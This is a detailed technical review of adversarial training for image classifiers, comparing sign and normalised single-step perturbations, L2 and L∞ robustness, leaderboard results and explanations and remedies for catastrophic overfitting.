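Label leaking inflates the accuracy in the FGSM row. The network has learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, which is why it scores 83.2% on perturbed images but only 74.9% on clean ones.

Most of the apparent robustness in the FGSM row is probably due to label leakage, judging by the row for the predicted class. A sign step away from the predicted class is identical to FGSM when the prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the perturbation encodes the wrong label and so gives the network no information beyond its own prediction. Training on these steps gave 40.0% at ε = 16, barely more than the 36.7% without adversarial training.

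Leakage is smaller on simpler data, which may be why nobody had noticed it. Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits on Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST classifier. Other single-step attacks that use the true label also leak, though less than FGSM. Iterative attacks don't, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing a defence with any single-step attack that uses the true label.

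They tested the normalised step and fast grad. L∞ with the least-likely-class attack, which avoids leakage but makes the comparison with the untrained network unfair. That attack is stronger than FGSM against a network without adversarial training. Another of their experiments provides a better baseline, because it applies the least-likely-class attack to a network without adversarial training and to one trained on that same attack:

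| Test ε | No adversarial training | Normalised step | Fast grad. L∞ | Sign step towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 33.2% | 39.7% | 74.0% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 74.5% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 73.9% |

Against this baseline, training on normalised steps helps at ε = 2 and ε = 4, makes no difference at 8 and does some harm at 16. The comparison is still imperfect because the networks in the first and last columns trained for longer. Longer training seems to make an undefended network slightly more vulnerable, so part of the 13-point gain at ε = 2 may come from stopping training early.

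### A step about 500 times shorter

The perturbations differ in size far more than the tests differ. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 colour images, so an input has 268,203 values. A sign step of 16 has an L2 length of 16 × √268,203, or about 8,290. According to the printed formula, the normalised step with ε = 16 has an L2 length of 16. It changes a typical pixel value by about 0.03 of a grey level, too small a change to store in an 8-bit image.

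If the code followed the formula, the normalised steps barely changed the training inputs. The network trained with these steps had a clean accuracy of 76.8%, the same as the network without adversarial training, which fits this explanation. The L2 budget would have had to be in the thousands for the two steps to be similarly strong. The table therefore can't show that the normalised direction is worse for training.

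Fast grad. L∞ is a fairer test of direction. It also follows the gradient, but scales it so that the largest entry has magnitude ε. If the derivatives were normally distributed, the step's length at ε = 16 would be about 1,700, more than a hundred times that of the normalised step. Real gradients are less even, so the actual step is shorter than this. Even with the longer step, the trained network is only 2.5 to 8 percentage points more accurate under attack than the one trained on normalised steps, and much less accurate than the one trained on sign steps towards the least likely class.

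That is weak evidence against training on the gradient's own direction. The fast grad. L∞ step is still at most about a fifth as long as the sign step, and it uses the true label. The label matters a great deal, since two sign steps of equal size gave 40.0% and 72.2% when aimed at different classes. All the test attacks were also sign steps, which favours networks trained on sign steps. A fair experiment would match the lengths, use the same target class for both steps and attack each network under both norms.

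### Single-step training against repeated attacks

Even the best of these networks resisted only single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the network trained on sign steps towards the least likely class by repeating the same kind of step, changing each pixel value by 1 each time. At ε = 16, which allowed 20 repetitions, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. At ε = 2 the figures were 29.1% and 23.3%. When the repeated steps moved away from the true class instead, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at ε = 16, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

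Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper network. Training on FGSM reduced it more, by nearly two percentage points in the comparison of single-step methods. Wider networks lost less of their accuracy to single-step attacks, and at twice the normal width they classified perturbed images almost as well as clean ones. Width helped less, and less consistently, against iterative attacks.

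Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but their models gained no robustness and became significantly less accurate on clean examples. They suggested that robustness might require much larger models.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that the poor transfer of repeated attacks gives some indirect protection. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM images also fooled the other copy at ε = 16, compared with 13% to 15% for the repeated least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the weights would then have to rely on single-step attacks, which the trained network resists. This argument is weaker now because momentum and other later changes made repeated attacks transfer much better.

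### Fast training with an L2 budget

Single-step training regained some credibility in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast is better than free*) started the sign step from a random point in the L∞ ball. Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained in six minutes and had 45% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their ImageNet classifier trained in 12 hours and reached 43% at 2/255.

Goodwin and colleagues applied the idea to L2, using a normalised step from a random start. They trained a ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1.0 and on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.0. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs, birds and fish. Both budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, Kurakin and colleagues' longest normalised steps were 0.06 long, so Goodwin and colleagues changed their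 Restricted ImageNet images by almost 50 times as much.

As on CIFAR-10, single-step training on Restricted ImageNet took slightly more than twice as long as ordinary training and about a third as long as seven-step training. On two graphics processors, ordinary training took 17.7 hours, single-step training took 39.8 and seven-step training took an estimated 127.5. With eight processors, the times fell to 8.4, 12.9 and 38.8 hours, so single-step training took about one and a half times as long as ordinary training. Goodwin and colleagues describe single-step training on eight processors as about as fast as ordinary training, which is true only if the ordinary training runs on two.

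The test attack was L2 PGD with twenty steps and ten random restarts, run over a range of budgets. Robust accuracy appears only as curves, without exact numbers. Networks trained with one step resist small perturbations better than networks trained with seven steps, but resist large ones less well. Both are far more robust than ordinary networks. A likely reason for the difference between them is that one step finds weaker perturbations than seven within the same ball, so single-step training acts like multi-step training with a smaller budget.

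This is the best available evidence that a normalised step of realistic length can train a robust image classifier. It has several weaknesses, though:

- For the Restricted ImageNet comparison, Goodwin and colleagues used someone else's pretrained seven-step network, so the number of steps may not be the only difference.
- They evaluated each network at the epoch with the highest accuracy under attack, and they chose that epoch on the validation images. With single-step CIFAR-10 training on two processors, it came about halfway through the run. The results therefore can't rule out a later collapse from catastrophic overfitting.
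- They didn't use AutoAttack. For one L∞ network trained with a single step, Mehouachi and Jabari measured a robust accuracy of 51.31% under fifty-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Multi-step L2 training also uses normalised steps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), for example, uses seven steps of length ε/5.

### Attacks under the other norm

An attacker can use a different norm from the one the defender trained on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using ten-step attacks under one norm or the other. They then tested every network against both norms, using 200-step attacks aimed at a random wrong class.

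Each network has a score that allows comparison across attacks of different strength. The score is the sum of the network's accuracies at six budgets, from barely harmful to very damaging, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against the same attack achieved at those budgets. A score of 100 means that the network's total equals that of the best networks trained against the attack. The table also gives the average score over six other attacks, including L1 perturbations, warping, and simulated snow and fog. Budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255.

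| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

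Robustness transfers between L∞ and L2 attacks in both directions, but not equally well. As the L∞ training budget grows, the score against L2 attacks first rises, then falls from 73.6 at ε = 4 to 41.9 at ε = 32. Networks trained under L2 keep most of their robustness to L∞ attacks even at the largest budget.

The scores can be converted back into average accuracies over the six budgets. The network trained with an L∞ budget of 16 averages 54% under L∞ attacks and 40% under L2 attacks. The one trained with an L2 budget of 2,400 averages 48% under L∞ attacks and 59% under L2 attacks, and its clean accuracy is two percentage points higher. A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use would do better with the L2-trained network.

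The shapes of the balls help to explain this. These images have 150,528 values, so a perturbation that changes each value by 6 has an L2 length of about 2,330. An L2 ball of radius 2,400 therefore contains every perturbation that changes no value by more than 6. It also contains perturbations that change about 2% of the values by 44 each, which training within an L∞ limit of 16 never includes. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the L∞ ball of radius 16 has a radius of only 16.

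Kang and colleagues also trained networks against both norms, computing two perturbations for each image and using the one with the higher loss. With an L∞ budget of 8 and an L2 budget of 2,400, the scores were 80.0 under L∞, 87.3 under L2 and 50.8 for the other attacks. L2 training alone achieves almost exactly the same scores with half the computation.

All the networks trained on ten-step attacks, so these results concern the norm and don't test whether one normalised step gives the same advantage. The accuracies are also higher than a leaderboard would show, because attacks towards a random wrong class are easier to resist than attacks that accept any mistake.

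### Defending against several norms at once

Newer work aims for robustness to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together and measures it by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. It is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a method designed for several norms, combines several expert networks and chooses among them according to the input. It still fails on most images when the attacker may choose the norm. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy against such an attacker, called union accuracy, is 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. Its accuracy under L1 attacks alone is 28.40%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, its union accuracy is 39.65% and its clean accuracy is 73.58%.

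Union accuracy depends heavily on the budgets. *S2O*, which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an existing multi-norm method, uses two sets of budgets on CIFAR-10. The first is 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. An L∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so the L2 ball contains all such perturbations and the L∞ test adds nothing in principle. The second set has 8/255 for L∞ and 1.5 for L2, and neither of these balls contains the other. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, tries L∞ budgets up to 0.3 but L2 budgets only up to 2.0. An L∞ perturbation of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 can have an L2 length of 16.6, so a model may do worst under one norm in such a test simply because that norm's budget allows larger perturbations.

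### The best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests each network with AutoAttack and lowers the network's reported accuracy under attack if someone finds a more effective attack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

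On CIFAR-10, the leading L∞ network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It comes from a 2024 study of scaling laws by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. The leading L2 network, by Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), has a robust accuracy of 84.97% at a budget of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 95.54%. The L2 budget is much smaller, allowing uniform changes of only about 2.3/255 per value, so the higher L2 figure doesn't mean that L2 attacks are easier to resist.

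These standings have changed little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's network first, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. There may be stronger networks that nobody has submitted.

Higher figures for both norms do appear in print. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the leading adversarially trained networks and added a filter before each activation function. If a value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The weights stay the same. Under AutoAttack this raised robust accuracy on all four tasks that they tested, but *RobustBench* lists lower figures:

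| Task and budget | Original network | With the filter, AutoAttack | With the filter, *RobustBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every case, the listed figure is slightly below the original network's. The filter's output is constant near the average, so its derivative there is zero, which leaves gradient attacks with less information. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking. They found that attacks adapted to the filter reduced the gain only slightly, but the leaderboard's figures suggest someone later found a better attack. The original networks' 73.71% and 84.97% are therefore safer to quote.

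Both leaders use adversarial training, and much of the recent progress has come from more training images. The leaderboard includes several versions of one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which differ in their training data:

| Training images | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 57.14% | 74.50% |
| With extra images (2020) | 65.87% | 80.53% |
| With images from a diffusion model (2021) | 64.20% | 80.42% |
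| With images from a better diffusion model (2023) | 70.69% | 84.97% |

A diffusion model can generate new images that resemble the training set. The training procedures also changed between these entries, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain is more than 10 points under both norms, which suggests that a shortage of data limits both L2 and L∞ training.

Networks trained with a single step rank near the bottom of the L∞ list. Wong and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, and a later refinement of fast training reaches 43.93%. Other networks of about the same size score between 51% and 59%, though most of them trained on additional images. Mehouachi and Jabari used a larger network, but their best single-step result at the same budget was 42.43%. At 4/255, their plain sign-step training reached 61.58%, so a single step can still give substantial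 protection when the budget is small. None of the 20 defended networks on the L2 list comes from a paper on single-step training, so there is no comparable figure for the normalised step.

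## The sudden collapse of single-step training and the role of the norm

Networks trained with a single step rank low on the leaderboard partly because the step has to stay small. Above a certain budget, a network can lose all its robustness to PGD within one epoch. Most of what researchers know about this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, comes from training on sign steps. If the L∞ budget causes the collapse, the normalised step would be a safer choice for fast training.

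### The epoch of the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with single sign steps of 8/255 and evaluated it on the test images throughout. For about the first 22 epochs, the single step was almost as damaging as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the sign step rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

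Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse. Over five runs, the final networks classified an average of 85.2% of clean images correctly, more than networks trained with ten-step PGD. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would conclude that training had suddenly improved.

Long adversarial training can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy slowly declines on the test images but stays high on the training images. Catastrophic overfitting is abrupt and destroys robustness on both. It can also occur with more than one step. With a budget of 16/255, two-step PGD training gave an average robust accuracy of 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others didn't.

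### The loss of local linearity

The sign step is the best perturbation in the L∞ ball if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. To measure how close the gradient is to constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. They call the average of this cosine "gradient alignment". It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the cosine between the sign step and the PGD perturbation fell with it.

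Single-step training rewards a low loss at the one point where the step lands. A network can achieve this by lowering the loss throughout the ball, which makes it robust, or by curving the loss surface so that the step lands in a small region of low loss with much higher losses nearby.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found direct signs of such bending when they tested a collapsed network with sign steps of different lengths. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255, but this pattern reversed for steps in the opposite direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists steps of particular lengths and fails at others.

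Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can collapse. Trained with sign steps of 10/255, it did so around epoch 6. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. On clean images its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU units set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive and changed the input gradient almost completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters that caused the collapse.

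They also prove that a very wide network of this kind with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. High initial alignment helps explain why single-step training works at first and fails only later.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start at a random point η in the L∞ ball, take a sign step of α = 1.25ε and clip the total perturbation to the ball. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, this raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

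Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied, since plain sign steps always end at a corner of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every ten-step PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the ball isn't necessary.

They argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Its root-mean-square length is

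√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For α = 1.25ε this is about 0.89ε√d, which, when ε is 8/255, is the length of a plain sign step of about 7/255. They therefore trained on plain sign steps of 7/255 without a random start. They stopped each run before any collapse and measured a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for plain steps of 8/255.

In a further experiment, they set varying fractions of the coordinates of sign perturbations of size 8/255 to zero, which reduces the Euclidean length but leaves the L∞ size unchanged. The error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the Euclidean length. An L∞ budget may therefore cause problems simply because it allows perturbations with a large Euclidean length.

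### Aligning the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss on perturbed images:

λ [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))],

where η is again a random point in the ball and λ sets the penalty's strength. Differentiating it requires double backpropagation, which makes training about three times as slow as plain single-step training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, with robust accuracy measured by fifty-step PGD with ten restarts.

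| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| Sign step, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Sign step, penalty on ‖g‖₂² | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| Sign step, GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, although at that budget the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. The penalty on ‖g‖₂² was unreliable at 16/255, where robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points. A short gradient can still change direction within the ball, and GradAlign targets only the direction. GradAlign therefore gives little robustness without the sign steps, because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep.

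The results on ImageNet are less consistent. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random-start version collapse to 0.1% while the plain sign step reached 20.6%. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) reported the reverse, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.08% for the plain step. Training procedures and random seeds seem to matter a good deal near the limit.

### Stronger noise and longer perturbations

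In Wong and colleagues' method, the noise and the sign step combined can change each pixel value by at most ε, so if the noise is large, clipping removes much of the step. De Jorge and colleagues instead treat the noise as part of the image. They add noise drawn uniformly from −2ε to 2ε to each pixel value, take a full sign step of ε from the noisy image, and don't clip the result to within ε of the original.

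This prevented the collapse at every perturbation budget tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, though a few settings needed more noise or a smaller step. It matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy with about a third of the computation.

The success of this method counts against the explanation based on length. If the noise and the signs are roughly independent, the perturbation has a typical length of √(4/3 + 1) ε√d, or about 1.53ε√d. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that is 2.66, compared with 1.74 for the plain sign step and 1.54 for Wong and colleagues' version. The most reliable of the three methods in training therefore has the longest perturbation, and the part of it that follows the gradient is alone as long as a plain sign step.

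De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step size separately. Without noise, robust accuracy was zero even with large steps. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7%, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. Collapse seems to depend on the length of the gradient step relative to the amount of noise.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at nearly the same method by removing parts of GradAlign until only the noise was left. At 16/255, the method reached 29.4% robust accuracy. Three other augmentations, which mask patches or blend images, all gave 0%, so the benefit doesn't come from data augmentation in general. Niu and colleagues attribute it to better local linearity, and de Jorge and colleagues' plots of the loss around images support this. Noise also scatters the points where the step lands, so the model gains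 little from a low loss at one of them.

### Concentrated gradients and the L∞ budget

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that single-step training collapsed under an L∞ budget but not under an L2 budget. They attribute the difference to the way the sign step treats a gradient that a few coordinates dominate. To measure this concentration they borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it describes how many sites an electron effectively occupies. Their version is

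PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)².

PR₁ equals d when all the derivatives have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. For the example gradient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2), it is 1.2²/0.5 = 2.88, so effectively about three of the four coordinates contribute. PR₁/d is the squared cosine of the angle between the normalised step and the sign step.

One hypothesis is that the collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates and the perturbation has an L∞ budget. Most of the sign step's length then lies along coordinates that barely affect the loss, and a multi-step attack can exploit the directions the step misses. In the accompanying CIFAR-10 runs, PR₁, which is lower when the gradient is more concentrated, fell sharply at the onset of the collapse.

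The timing fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if the collapse caused the concentration. When the collapse begins, the whole gradient changes, and de Jorge and colleagues found that its length grows by several orders of magnitude. In their supplement, they describe a more complicated pattern, in which the ratio rises moderately, drops and then partly recovers, and they call the analysis preliminary.

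Concentration alone can't be sufficient. PR₁ describes the gradient at a single point, not how it changes nearby. For a linear classifier, the sign step is the worst perturbation in the L∞ ball however concentrated the weights are. The hypothesis must therefore also include curvature and explain why concentrated gradients would produce it or make it more harmful.

Mehouachi and Jabari also use the ratio to explain why noise helps. They prove that adding independent noise to a gradient probably raises PR₁ if the noise is larger than enough of the gradient's small entries. Noise smaller than every entry slightly lowers PR₁ on average. This resembles the finding that only strong noise prevents the collapse at large budgets, but the proof covers noise added directly to the gradient. Noise added to the image changes the gradient through the network, and those changes may not be independent across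 coordinates.

### Choosing p for each image

Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy is an Lp step with p between 2 and ∞. The angle between this step and the gradient grows with p, and they choose p separately for each image so that the angle is slightly smaller than it would be for the sign step.

Let q be the dual exponent, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ be each coordinate's share of the gradient. For q close to 1, the cosine is approximately

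√(PR₁/d) · [1 + (q − 1)ΔH], where ΔH = Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ − (1/d) Σ log ρᵢ.

The entropy gap ΔH is zero when all the shares are equal. A parameter β sets the fraction by which the angle should shrink. If φ is the angle between the gradient and the sign step, the target cosine is τ = cos((1 − β)φ), and solving for q gives

q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH.

For the example gradient, φ is 32° and ΔH is 0.39. With β = 0.1, the target angle is about 29°, which gives q = 1.085 and p ≈ 13. The step is then ε(0.95, 0.90, 0.82, −0.87), which is much closer to the sign step than to the normalised one. The experiments used β between 0.01 and 0.1. If a gradient's components resemble draws from a normal distribution, β = 0.01 gives a p of about 140.

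### Results of the adaptive method

On CIFAR-10 with a large network, adaptive training avoided the collapse at every budget up to 16/255. At 16/255, its robust accuracy under fifty-step PGD was 37.2%, compared with 25.1% for de Jorge and colleagues' noise method. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank from 12 points to about 3, with adaptive training at 25.9% and the noise method at 22.5%. On ImageNet at 6/255, adaptive training reached 19.8% under PGD, compared with 17.1% for the noise method.

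Mehouachi and Jabari report inconsistent results for random-start training, one of the baselines. At 8/255, its robust accuracy is 0.00% under PGD in one table and 35.8% under AutoAttack in another. AutoAttack should give the lower figure, so the entries presumably come from different runs, only some of which collapsed.

A more even comparison uses the FastAT Benchmark, which trains every method with the same ResNet-18 code and tests the checkpoint that did best on validation images. These are results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds:

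| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time relative to sign step |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Lp step | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| Sign step after strong unclipped noise | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| Sign step with GradAlign | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Sign step, noisy start, consistency term | 45.96% | 1.40 |
| Adaptive Lp step, noisy start, consistency term | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| NuAT, the best single-step method | 50.10% | 1.47 |
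| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 3.52 |

The consistency term penalises differences between the network's scores at the noisy starting point and at the perturbed image. With this term and the noisy start, the adaptive method comes within half a point of the best single-step result, but it takes 42% longer than sign-step training. The plain version takes only 2% longer, but it produces slightly less robust networks than adding strong noise does.

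Most of the gain in the combined version seems to come from the two additions. With the same additions, the sign step reached 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on two of the three seeds, only 0.3 points below the adaptive version, though its clean accuracy was about three points lower. On the third seed it collapsed at epoch 37, when its accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16%. The adaptive step may therefore mainly improve stability, but one collapse in three runs is weak evidence.

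The adaptive step doesn't always prevent the collapse. In the benchmark, the plain version with β = 0.04 collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset. In separate 200-epoch runs with a larger network, they saw only slow robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Norm or length?

The comparison behind the claim about norms changes both the norm and the length of the step. Mehouachi and Jabari trained one network with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of 1.74, and another with an L2 budget of 32/255, a length of about 0.13. Only the first network collapsed, and its steps were about 14 times as long. A sign step with a length of 0.13 would change each value by about 0.6/255, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with sign steps of up to 6/255, so neither kind of step would probably have caused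 a collapse at that length.

The same problem affects their experiments with fixed values of p. They kept ε at 8/255 while lowering p, but the greatest Euclidean length of an Lp step is εd^(1/2 − 1/p), which falls with p. For CIFAR-10 this gives:

| p | Greatest L2 length | Sign step of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1/255 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 4.8/255 |
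| 32 | 1.35 | 6.2/255 |
| ∞ | 1.74 | 8/255 |

On CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari found that training stayed stable up to a p between 16 and 32. The corresponding sign steps are 4.8/255 and 6.2/255, close to the 6/255 at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain sign-step training reached its limit. The networks differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidence, but step length alone could explain this result without any special role for the norm.

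The adaptive runs are harder to explain by step length. With p around 140, a step can be up to 94% as long as the sign step, equivalent to about 7.6/255, yet training at 8/255 didn't collapse. Training with a fixed p of 32 eventually did collapse, even though its steps are shorter. Adapting p to each image therefore seems to help. But the method lowers p when an image's gradient concentrates, and this also shortens the step. Training on sign steps shortened, image by image, to the length of the corresponding Lp steps could separate the two effects, but Mehouachi and Jabari don't include this control.

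A direct test of the norm would train the same network on normalised steps with a length of about 1.74 and track its accuracy under multi-step attacks to the last epoch. Neither Mehouachi and Jabari's paper and supplement nor Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper and appendices contains such a run. Goodwin and colleagues ran a closer test, using normalised steps of length 1.0 from a random start. But a sign step of that length changes each input value by only 4.6/255, and they reported results from the best epoch, not the last. This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the normalised step avoids the collapse at lengths where the sign step fails.

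### The collapse as a hidden trigger

A backdoor attack plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small pattern that always appears with a particular label. The network learns to respond to the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network treats single-step perturbations similarly. One pathway processes the image, and another recognises the perturbation and recovers the correct class from it.

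This would explain why the network classifies single-step attacked images so well but fails under PGD, whose perturbations lack the trigger. To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the sign perturbations of each class to extract a common pattern, then added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from it. In random-start training on CIFAR-10, the term raised final accuracy under fifty-step PGD from 0% to 21.0%, but lowered clean accuracy from 80.8% to 73.3%. This is better evidence than a correlation with the collapse because the experiment changes the suspected cause.

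Zhao and colleagues also found that the sign perturbations of different classes form separate groups before the collapse but overlap completely afterwards. This seems odd if the perturbations now carry the label. Since Zhao and colleagues describe the trigger as weak, it may be too small a part of the perturbation to show up in that analysis.

Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse soon returned. A more lasting remedy is to penalise weights far from their layer's average, to stop a separate pathway from forming. This is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, where one filter grew much larger than the others.

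If the trigger account is right, the norm could matter for a reason unrelated to length. The sign step turns even a tiny derivative into a change of ±ε, so a network could put a pattern into the perturbation through derivatives too small to have much other effect. The normalised step would turn the same derivatives into tiny changes, so the pattern would be faint. This is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues extracted their trigger from sign steps, not normalised ones.

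### Correcting the step for curvature

Teymourian and colleagues keep the sign direction but adjust the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let s = sign(g). Along s, a second-order approximation of the loss is

J + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² sᵀHs,

where α is the step size and H the Hessian. If the loss curves downwards in this direction, it peaks at α\* = −‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs). Computing H would be expensive, but the gradient after a step, g′ = g + αHs, contains the necessary information. Substituting it gives

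α\* = α/(1 − r), where r = s·g′/‖g‖₁.

The ratio r is the share of the initial slope that remains at the end of the step. If half the slope remains, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the end of the step. If r is negative, the step has passed the peak. The weight update already requires a backward pass at the perturbed image, and extending that pass to the input gives g′ with almost no extra computation.

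Their method, SORA, replaces α in the numerator with 0.02 and limits the step to 2ε. It takes r from a running average over earlier batches, which assumes that curvature changes slowly and affects all images alike. It then starts from a random point in the ball and moves each coordinate by a random amount between 0 and α\*. At ε = 8/255, SORA uses the maximum step when r is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, r stayed above this level for almost all of training, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step size changed constantly.

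Some earlier remedies carry over poorly to new data such as PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA had a robust accuracy of 35.5% on this dataset, compared with 1.9% for de Jorge and colleagues' strong noise and 0.4% for the plain sign step. On 100 classes of ImageNet the differences were smaller, with 18.6% for SORA and 15.5% for strong noise.

Teymourian and colleagues' tests on PathMNIST mainly support the adaptive length, although they stress the value of varying the perturbations. Removing the adaptive length reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between coordinates reduced it only to 45.4%. SORA's perturbations can also be longer than plain sign steps, which is further evidence that length alone doesn't cause the collapse.

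The cosine between g and g′ can give early warning of the collapse. In one sign-step run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the single step. The calculation also works when the step follows g itself, and Teymourian and colleagues derive the best step size for that direction too. An experimenter could therefore track the cosine while training on normalised steps of increasing length, and see whether it collapses at the lengths where sign-step training fails.
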